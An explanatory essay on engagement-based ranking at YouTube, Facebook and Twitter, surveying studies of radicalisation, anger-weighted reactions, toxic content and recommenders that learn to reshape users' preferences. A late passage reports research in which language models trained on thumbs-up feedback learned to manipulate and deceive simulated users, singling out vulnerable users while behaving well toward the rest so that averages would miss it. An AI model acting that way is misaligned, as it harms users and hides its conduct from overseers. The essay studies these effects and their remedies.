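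*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) uses the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Most of this data predates the demotion or its full effect. The researchers labelled political channels from far left to far right and looked at which page a person had visited just before each video. The table shows some of the results as percentages of views.

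| Page visited just before | Far-right videos | Centrist videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8 | 32.0 | 40.1 |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| Search | 6.4 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Channel page | 6.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Outside website | 41.3 | 40.2 | 33.7 |

People reached both far-right and centrist videos more often from outside websites than from another video. The recommender's share could be larger than the first row shows, because YouTube also fills much of the homepage with recommendations. The two rows add up to about 44% for far-right videos and 51% for left-leaning ones. These figures don't suggest that the recommender had a special role in far-right viewing.

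Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos did not become more common as a YouTube visit went on, and were no more common in longer visits. An increase would be expected if recommendations pulled people towards extremes. Viewers of far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right sites. The far-right share of watch time grew from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, but the group that mainly watched far-right channels did not grow. The records did not include the recommendations people saw and ignored.

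*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) draws on data from 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension. From July to December 2020, it recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them. The study used experts' lists to identify 290 extremist channels, such as David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for over a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

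Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 15% watched anything from an alternative one. Viewing was concentrated, with 0.6% of participants accounting for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. In a survey two years earlier, these viewers had tended to express hostility to women and resentment of Black people. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels, and people who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels. About half of the views of each kind of channel followed a visit to a site other than YouTube, compared with 42% for mainstream news.

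Chen and colleagues counted a rabbit hole only when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and was not subscribed to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits but to 3% of participants, and to 1% for extremist channels alone. YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States, so 1% would be about 2.5 million people if the sample is representative.

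However, the recommender gave viewers of these channels more of the same. Of the recommendations shown beside videos from alternative channels, 48% led to another alternative video. For extremist channels, 41% led to another extremist video. Subscribers to alternative channels received 53% of all recommendations of alternative videos. YouTube's 70% figure excludes recommendations of videos from channels people subscribe to, which may be a large part of what the keenest viewers see.

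A subscription shows that someone is interested in a channel now, but not how that interest began. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) notes that recommendations could have introduced people in Chen's study to the channels they subscribed to. Some participants may have followed recommendations to increasingly extreme channels before 2019 and then subscribed.

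Automated accounts, or sock puppets, let researchers control the viewing history. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 of them. Each watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece, then followed the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of the watched videos that matched their leaning moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts.

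The share of videos from channels on lists of conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic sources did grow as the accounts followed recommendations. It never exceeded 2.5%, but over 32% of the accounts encountered at least one such video, as did up to 40% of the very right-wing accounts. The lists are broad and include channels labelled "socialist" and "religious conservative". The accounts also accepted every recommendation, unlike real users.

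*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared what people chose to watch with what they would have watched by following recommendations. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed recommendations, one picking the top suggestion, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage. Across 125 histories, these three watched less partisan material on average than the first. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

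When a bot with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. Their comparison supports only the narrower claim that a real person's picks were more partisan than the recommender's. That person chose the 60 videos while YouTube was recommending things to them, so the first bot represents a human picking among recommendations, not viewing without a recommender.

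Together, the studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommender was pushing large numbers of Americans into extremism after 2019. There is less evidence for earlier years, because researchers have browsing records from that period but not the recommendations. There is also little evidence for phones or other countries, because the studies of real viewers recorded activity on computers in the United States.

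### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook moved in nearly the opposite direction, from passive viewing towards active responses. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would promote "meaningful social interactions" instead of concentrating on helping people find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for us, while passive viewing may not be. He expected time on Facebook to fall, and soon reported that showing fewer viral videos had already cut it by about 50 million hours a day.

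Internal Facebook documents later pointed to a less flattering motive as well. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the site. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of these documents, which Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* used in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021).

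Under Facebook's new points system, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. A significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a long, furious comment could qualify. Facebook adjusted the points according to how closely the people interacting were connected.

A team of data scientists at Facebook soon wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". Other researchers at the company found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that the most divisive articles BuzzFeed published were the ones that spread.

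Political parties also told Facebook that its algorithm encouraged negative posts. In an internal report from April 2019, researchers recorded that one Polish party had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the party blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own estimates, and a party that chose to run a nasty campaign has a reason to blame Facebook. Their complaints are still some evidence, because they were objecting to something that seemed to work in their favour.

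The angry reaction provides better evidence, because Facebook changed its weight separately. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus in *The Washington Post* (2021), reports that when Facebook gave reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017, an employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to four likes in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, and in September 2020 the company cut the weight to zero. According to the company's own analysis, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

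A company spokesperson replied to the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded divisive posts, which could be so even if America's divisions are much older. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, addressed this claim more directly. He told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage.

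### Who noticed the damage?

YouTube and Facebook revised their rewards, but the theorem on updating the proxy also requires someone to know which neglected quantity now matters most. Both companies got that knowledge from sources other than the reward. YouTube needed viewing records to see that clicks were a misleading measure, surveys to see that minutes watched were too, and paid evaluators to identify false claims that satisfied viewers. Facebook relied on researchers who classified posts and interviewed political parties.

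Platforms took years to change their rewards. YouTube demoted borderline videos seven years after it adopted watch time, and Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction in its ranking three years after an employee warned about reactions. Each new measurement also covers only what somebody thought to measure, which may be why the conspiracy theories YouTube had named became rare in its recommendations while others continued to appear.

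Even when platforms noticed the damage, they were less willing to make repairs that threatened their headline measure. Several repairs didn't reduce use, since demoting tabloid videos increased watch time and ignoring anger left activity unchanged. In 2020, Facebook's staff proposed to stop boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company had already done this for civic and health topics. According to the notes of the manager who presented the idea, Zuckerberg wouldn't extend the change if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had introduced to protect its users' well-being. Facebook did accept less viewing time in 2018, but it was worried then about losing users altogether.

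Platforms can also reverse these changes. In August 2021 Facebook said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that it would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like any other content. It would again use likes and viewing to help predict what users found meaningful. That July, Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had increased time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in one quarter.

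YouTube still says it aims to recommend videos that people want to watch and will value. On an undated help page, it says that the homepage relies primarily on watch history and repeats its commitment to limit borderline videos. By March 2021, YouTube had extended its demotion of these videos to every country where it operates. It aims to keep views of borderline videos that come from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5%.

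## Does engagement ranking show people what they say they want?

People can want something without valuing it. Guests at a party may empty a bowl of potato chips while hoping that somebody will take it away, and a host who refills it has misread them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of a platform that makes the same mistake. The platform tries to make users happy, but it only has data on how long they stay.

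### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long. They count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's utility.

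Four numbers describe a visit:

- Value (*v*) is what the reflective self gets from an average item while it is still interested.
- The outside option (*W*) is what the user would have got from spending that time elsewhere.
- Span (*q*) is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- Moreishness (*p*) is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it gets nothing from the feed, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*. So:

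session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The user stays away if the utility would be negative. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the items become more moreish.

| Moreishness | Unwanted extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
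| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | (would be 9) | 0 | 0 |

Every extra item makes the session longer and the user worse off. Sessions reach their maximum of ten items when the visit is worth nothing to the user. Past that point, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes. The company would see engagement rise steadily until users suddenly quit. The risk of losing users therefore only deters the company from making the feed worse for them than no feed at all.

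Better content can lengthen sessions too. If nothing tempts the impulsive self and *q* rises to 0.875, the user again sees eight items on average but gets a utility of 8 instead of 2. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length. An outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to improve the feed would have the same problem if it recorded only behaviour.

Moreish items may also be more enjoyable. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. Utility then rises with session length until *p* reaches about 0.55, where the user sees 6.2 items and gets a utility of 6.5. After that, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at about 14.5 items. Optimising the proxy therefore raises utility at first and then lowers it, as in the feed with four attributes.

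The model shows that users can have long sessions and still be unhappy, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self is right, but somebody who meant to watch for ten minutes and laughed for thirty may not have made a mistake. Finally, it assumes that users can predict what a visit will be worth to them, but people who underestimate how long they will be stuck may keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off.

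### What Twitter's ranking chose

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms add other data to their records of behaviour. The obvious way to do this is to ask users about the posts they see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), working outside Twitter, asked its users about these posts for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. Each participant used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from the participant's engagement-ranked feed and covered the screen so that the participant couldn't read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts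 in random order. For each post, they judged what the author felt, reported what they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered a post political, they also rated its leaning, its hostility towards the author's opponents and its effect on their view of each side.

The table shows the main differences between the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. The researchers asked about partisanship, hostility and the two sides only for political posts.

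| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Anger was already common in the chronological feed, where 52% of political posts expressed it, and engagement ranking raised that share to 62%. Ranking also raised the share expressing hostility to the other side from 38% to 46%.

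Milli and colleagues expected engagement ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test their rankings for whether users come back. Readers felt slightly happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers registered their plan in advance and tested 26 outcomes. With that many, one or two would probably look significant by chance, but every significant result remained significant after a correction for this. The results were also similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the posts in place of the readers.

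Users preferred the posts that engagement ranking showed them only slightly over those they would have seen in date order. For political posts, they preferred date order's selection, so the small overall gain presumably came from posts about other things. Internal experiments at Twitter had found that engagement ranking also makes people spend more time on the site, so an engineer looking only at behaviour would have seen a clear success.

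The audit compares two feeds for the same person, so the differences can't be due simply to people choosing to follow angry accounts. But like most comparisons with a chronological feed, it can't separate the effect of reordering posts from the effect of adding strangers' posts. Participants also had to consider every post, even ones they would normally scroll past. They were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

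The study covers one platform over two and a half weeks, and X has since rebuilt its ranking and changed the weights. It also measures reactions immediately after reading. A slightly worse opinion of the other party may fade by the evening, so experiments on lasting political effects need to follow people for longer. But the study may also understate the ranking's long-run effect. People tend to follow accounts that the feed shows them, and authors learn what gets attention, so years of engagement ranking had probably already shaped the chronological feed.

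### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, −1 if the participant did not, and 0 if the participant was indifferent. They kept the ten highest-scoring posts out of the roughly twenty they had for that person, breaking ties at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness. Its posts were also less partisan and less hostile, mostly because it left out posts from the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The researchers found no significant difference between the feeds in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

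Showing people the posts they say they want may therefore leave them seeing mostly political posts they agree with. With engagement ranking, 16% of political posts came from the reader's opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. Whether seeing more of these posts benefits readers depends on what the posts say, and many of the posts that engagement ranking picks are hostile.

The drawback may be avoidable. In a variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts that weren't hostile to political opponents, rather than at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more posts from their own side. The researchers also had only about twenty posts per person to rank, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. With thousands of candidates, a platform might find civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to read. Since nobody used the third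 feed, the study can't show whether people would have spent less time on it or come to like it less.

### Quick choices and prejudice

Lerman argues that recommenders learn fast reactions best. If so, and if people's snap decisions are more prejudiced than their careful ones, a recommender trained on snap decisions should produce more prejudiced rankings. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity*.

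In a laboratory experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggest a particular race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock, and were told this was plenty of time. People favoured recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and by 1.4 points when not.

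Agan and colleagues then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. The recommender trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the one trained on unrushed choices ranked them about one place higher.

In a repeat with 753 white men, the men's choices showed no statistically significant favouritism, rushed or not. But recommenders trained on those choices favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places for rushed choices and 1.9 for unrushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages over many choices, which removes much of the random variation between them. Sorting then turns a slight difference in the predicted chance of a click into a difference of whole places. This is plausible, but averaging and sorting could also magnify a pattern that arose by chance. The repeat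 is better evidence that ranking can enlarge a bias than that haste creates one.

The researchers then compared Facebook's News Feed, where people react to posts quickly, with "People You May Know", which suggests new friends and where people take more care. In a survey of 300 users, people reported this difference. On video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated posts among the first 60 in their feed, from 1 for "can skip" to 7 for one they definitely wanted to see. The interviewers noted the apparent race of each friend who had posted.

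Facebook tended to rank posts higher when people wanted to see them. But when users rated posts equally, it ranked those by friends of another race lower. Posts by same-race friends in the bottom quarter of the ratings ranked nearly as high as posts by other friends in the next quarter. Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias of this kind in the friend suggestions shown to 436 of the users. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

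Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that haste caused the bias. It does show that the News Feed differed from users' own ratings in a consistent direction.

Ranking by users' ratings would have moved posts by friends of other races higher on Facebook, but on Twitter it gave people fewer posts from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, ranking by considered choices would make a feed fairer to friends of other races but not to political opponents.

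### Hiding toxic posts

If engagement reflects what people want, removing posts they find unpleasant should make them use a platform more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In the summer of 2022, they recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. After recording everyone's activity for two weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants for six weeks. Participants knew that the extension might change their pages, but not that it would hide toxic content.

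A machine-learning model estimated what share of people would call each text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make somebody leave a discussion. According to the paper, the extension hid texts that scored above 0.3, though one of the researchers gave the threshold as 0.2 in a later summary for ProMarket. The extension removed about 7% of what the platforms would have shown, and the average toxicity of what participants saw fell by 73%.

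People then spent 9% less time on Facebook, a drop of 1.3 minutes a day, and 7% less on YouTube, with no clear change on Twitter. Facebook showed them 27% fewer advertisements. They spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other social sites such as Reddit, so a company that made its feed less toxic might lose some business to rivals. The average toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

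These results don't show whether participants were better off. A final survey found no significant change in their well-being, or in what they would pay to keep the extension for another month. Only about half of them answered it, so it could have missed a modest effect. A filter might even do harm, since a later experiment found that hiding toxic content worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression.

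To study welfare more directly, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate online experiment with 4,120 Americans. Participants practised for a paid job typing 100 social media posts. For some participants, one practice post expressed hatred of either Black people or, in a milder version, Mondays. Others saw either an obscene insult or a polite statement that the reader was misguided. Participants earned nothing for opening the comments, but the toxic versions raised the share who did so by 6.1 percentage points. The average share across all versions was about 34%.

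Participants then stated the lowest pay they would accept for the full job. If people like what they engage with, they should ask for less after seeing a toxic post. The average request was $13.61, and those who had seen the racist post asked for $0.62 more than those who had seen the post about Mondays. Participants found the obscene insult more entertaining than the polite version, but it made practically no difference to the pay they asked for.

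The extra $0.62 is weak evidence of a loss. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped the pilot participants, or when they kept only people who had passed every comprehension test. In the paper's January 2025 abstract, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". In the May 2026 revision of the abstract, they say that toxic content arouses curiosity and no longer mention welfare. The experiments give good reason to think that toxic posts hold people's attention, but much less reason to think that seeing them makes readers worse off.

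### Do people say what they want, or what sounds good?

People who enjoy political fights may not want to admit it to a researcher. If many participants hid their tastes in this way, the engagement-ranked feed could be closer to what they want than their answers suggest.

Agan and colleagues reply that their participants didn't know the study was about race. When they asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. They also argue that a wish to look unprejudiced should have affected the ratings of suggested friends too, producing a gap there as well. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because participants rated how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was. They had much less reason to misreport whether they recognised somebody.

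In the Twitter audit, respondents' answers don't look especially flattering. The feed built from those answers kept attacks on respondents' opponents, whereas people who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have rejected hostile posts whoever the target was. But respondents may see nothing embarrassing about those attacks.

The typing job deals with the problem better, because a dishonest answer could cost the participant money. The job would go to whoever asked for the least, at the second-lowest price named. People who exaggerated their dislike of toxic posts risked losing work they would have been happy to do. But the evidence of a loss in this experiment was fragile.

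The wish to look good affects behaviour too. When the extension hid toxic posts, people opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter, but how much they liked, posted and reposted did not change consistently across the platforms. Other users can see likes but not clicks on the comments. Ranking by likes may therefore partly reward what people are willing to endorse in public, while ranking by clicks may reward what makes them curious. Private surveys avoid some of both problems, which is one reason to use them in the reward, but respondents still have to think about the questions.

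## Can a recommender learn to change what its users want?

Clicks and survey answers record what a user wants now, but what users want depends partly on what they have already seen. Someone who watches a chess video out of curiosity may be searching for chess videos a month later. A preference shift is a change that recommendations cause in what a user wants.

Some users are easier to please than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons. A platform may have much more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. Predictable users are also easier to please, because the recommender fills fewer slots with wrong guesses. A system rewarded for total engagement over weeks can therefore increase its reward either by finding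 better items for the user or by making the user easier to please, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

### A two-step example

Suppose a recommender shows a user two items, one after the other, and earns 1 point per click. At first the user has a 0.5 chance of clicking on a documentary and a 0.3 chance of clicking on celebrity gossip (the numbers are invented). Seeing a gossip item, clicked or not, changes the user's taste, so that the chance for gossip rises to 0.8 and the chance for documentaries falls to 0.1. Seeing a documentary doesn't change either chance.

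| First item | Second item | First chance | Second chance | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | Documentary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Documentary | Gossip | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gossip | Documentary | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Gossip | Gossip | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A recommender whose reward covers only the next item shows a documentary both times. One that maximises the total reward across both recommendations starts with gossip, although the user will probably ignore it, because a second gossip item is then very likely to get a click. The user ends up with narrower tastes. The software can learn this without any concept of taste, simply from data in which early gossip tends to come before more clicks.

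### Feedback loops without planning

One-step ranking can cause the same shift by accident. If the user's chance of clicking on gossip had started at 0.6, the one-step recommender would have shown gossip first and narrowed the user's taste without planning ahead. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how this can become a runaway loop. Preferences and behaviour affect each other, so a system that keeps responding to clicks can gradually change what it is trying to predict.

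Another loop narrows the feed while the user's taste stays the same. As *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains, a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a category rarely shows it. The user then has few chances to respond to that category, so the system collects little evidence of its mistake.

Neither loop rewards the system for changing the user, but reinforcement learning can. In this kind of training, software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over many steps. The number of steps it takes into account is called its horizon. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports that large platforms such as Facebook had already begun to adopt the method. X's scoring formula, which covers one post at a time, is closer to one-step ranking.

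### What recommenders learned in simulations

The three main demonstrations of this incentive all use simulated users, whose tastes change according to rules that the researchers wrote.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask whether a system rewarded only for the present step could still learn to influence the future. They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and warn that changing the training method can reveal it.

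Their first tests involved no users. In one, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating added 1 to the reward in the next round. Programs trained only on the current reward almost always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now cooperated, especially in large populations. Copies that had been cooperating were already receiving the extra reward when they were compared with the others, so they tended to survive.

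Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with 20 recommenders. They assumed that seeing an article on a topic made users more interested in that topic, and that users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Every ten steps, population-based training kept the recommenders that predicted clicks most accurately. This selection made accuracy rise sooner and users' interests change faster and further. The audience also changed faster, and typically consisted of a single type of user after a few hundred steps. A recommender can thus make clicks easier to predict by changing who uses the service as well as what they want. The additional change under selection appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

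A company's A/B tests also choose between versions by their later results, so in principle they could favour a version that changes users, even if the ranking model only predicts the next click. But the experiment tested twenty copies every ten steps, which companies don't do, and it doesn't show whether ordinary A/B testing selects strongly enough to have this effect.

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender with an explicit long-term reward. They define user tampering as influencing a user's preferences or opinions to increase later engagement. To check for it, they ask whether the system would ever recommend something different if its recommendations had no effect on what users want.

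The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. There are five types of user, such as the "strong left" user, who initially clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, their chance of clicking on left-wing items rises, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click on right-wing items when they see left-wing ones. This rule simplifies a finding from social media research that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

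The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward that will follow from each action. For left-wing users, it began by showing mostly left-wing and centrist items, which revealed the user's type. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it showed mostly right-wing items, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed left-wing items, which the user now liked much more. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whose tastes couldn't be changed in this simulation, got centrist items.

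A much simpler recommender did about as well. It chose the first ten items at random and then stuck with whichever source had got the most clicks per item. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as another reason for concern, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy even though it wasn't needed for a good score. The result also means tampering brought little extra engagement. However, about three of the ten random items would have come from the opposing side, so the simple recommender polarised its users a little too.

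Carroll and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably when their tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees, which makes them easier to engage. The rule for how tastes change comes from an economic theory in which people partly adopt whatever preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy.

The long-horizon recommender moved users to one part of the circle and scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a one-step recommender. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the one-step recommender scored 1.99. The one-step recommender had moved users in the same direction, but less far.

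All three studies built in the effect of content on taste, so we can't learn from them whether real users change in these ways or by how much. They show that common training methods can find and exploit such an effect if it exists and is easy to detect. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting is like that. Real people may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions, recommendations eventually stop affecting such a user's opinion directly.

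### Evidence beyond the simulations

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice. This is difficult to measure because a recommender and its users change at the same time. An experiment on X found lasting changes in whom users follow, but the accounts people follow also determine what they see next, so the result doesn't show how much their underlying tastes changed.

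*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, which reports a field experiment, explains in its theoretical part why it is hard to tell whether a recommender has changed people's interests or learned more about them. Suppose a platform temporarily shows people more cookery videos, and their feeds still contain more of them months later. The videos may have given people a new interest in cookery, or the platform may have discovered an interest they already had, because the temporary increase gave them their first real chance to click on such videos. To separate these explanations, researchers could offer everybody the same selection of videos outside the personalised feed and compare what people choose.

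The nearest example of a trained system comes from language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everybody else, so an average over all users could easily miss the manipulation.

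A recommender has less freedom than a language model because it selects existing items instead of writing something for one person. It also usually learns from clicks and viewing time rather than explicit approval. But both kinds of system can learn to treat some users differently, as the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did. Williams and Carroll's study also used simulated users, so it adds evidence about what training can produce, but not about how real people respond.

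### Removing the incentive

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon. The one-step recommender in the gossip example gains nothing by sacrificing the first click. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified setting, that if a permanently changed user yields a higher average reward than the original user could, changing the user becomes the best strategy once the horizon is long enough.

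But short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less. A one-step system's reward leaves out that lost trust, so the system keeps recommending clickbait. Over a longer horizon, the lost trust can outweigh the click, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence users, because one long enough to include delayed harms also includes the delayed rewards of influencing them.

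It is also hard to be sure that a system has a short horizon. In Krueger and colleagues' game, each program's reward covered only one round, but selection between programs still favoured those that invested in the next round. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each program to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another program would receive the benefit. This mostly worked in the game, but not in the simulated news service.

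*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes another remedy, which keeps the long horizon but gives the system no credit for reward it gains by changing the user. When the system considers an action, it calculates later rewards as if the user's tastes had developed as they would have under a default action. In the gossip example, if the default leaves the user's taste unchanged, starting with gossip counts for at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 expected clicks, so the recommender starts with a documentary. It can still plan ahead in acceptable ways, such as earning the user's loyalty with good recommendations.

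The system still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. In Farquhar and colleagues' illustration, a machine's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary machine pushes the person into the river. The modified machine takes the long way round, but if the person has fallen in anyway, it uses the short path. Similarly, a recommender could respond to a user's new interest in politics without having an incentive to create it.

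Removing a recommender's incentive to change users' interests doesn't stop it from changing them. When Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in the simulated news service, users' interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see.

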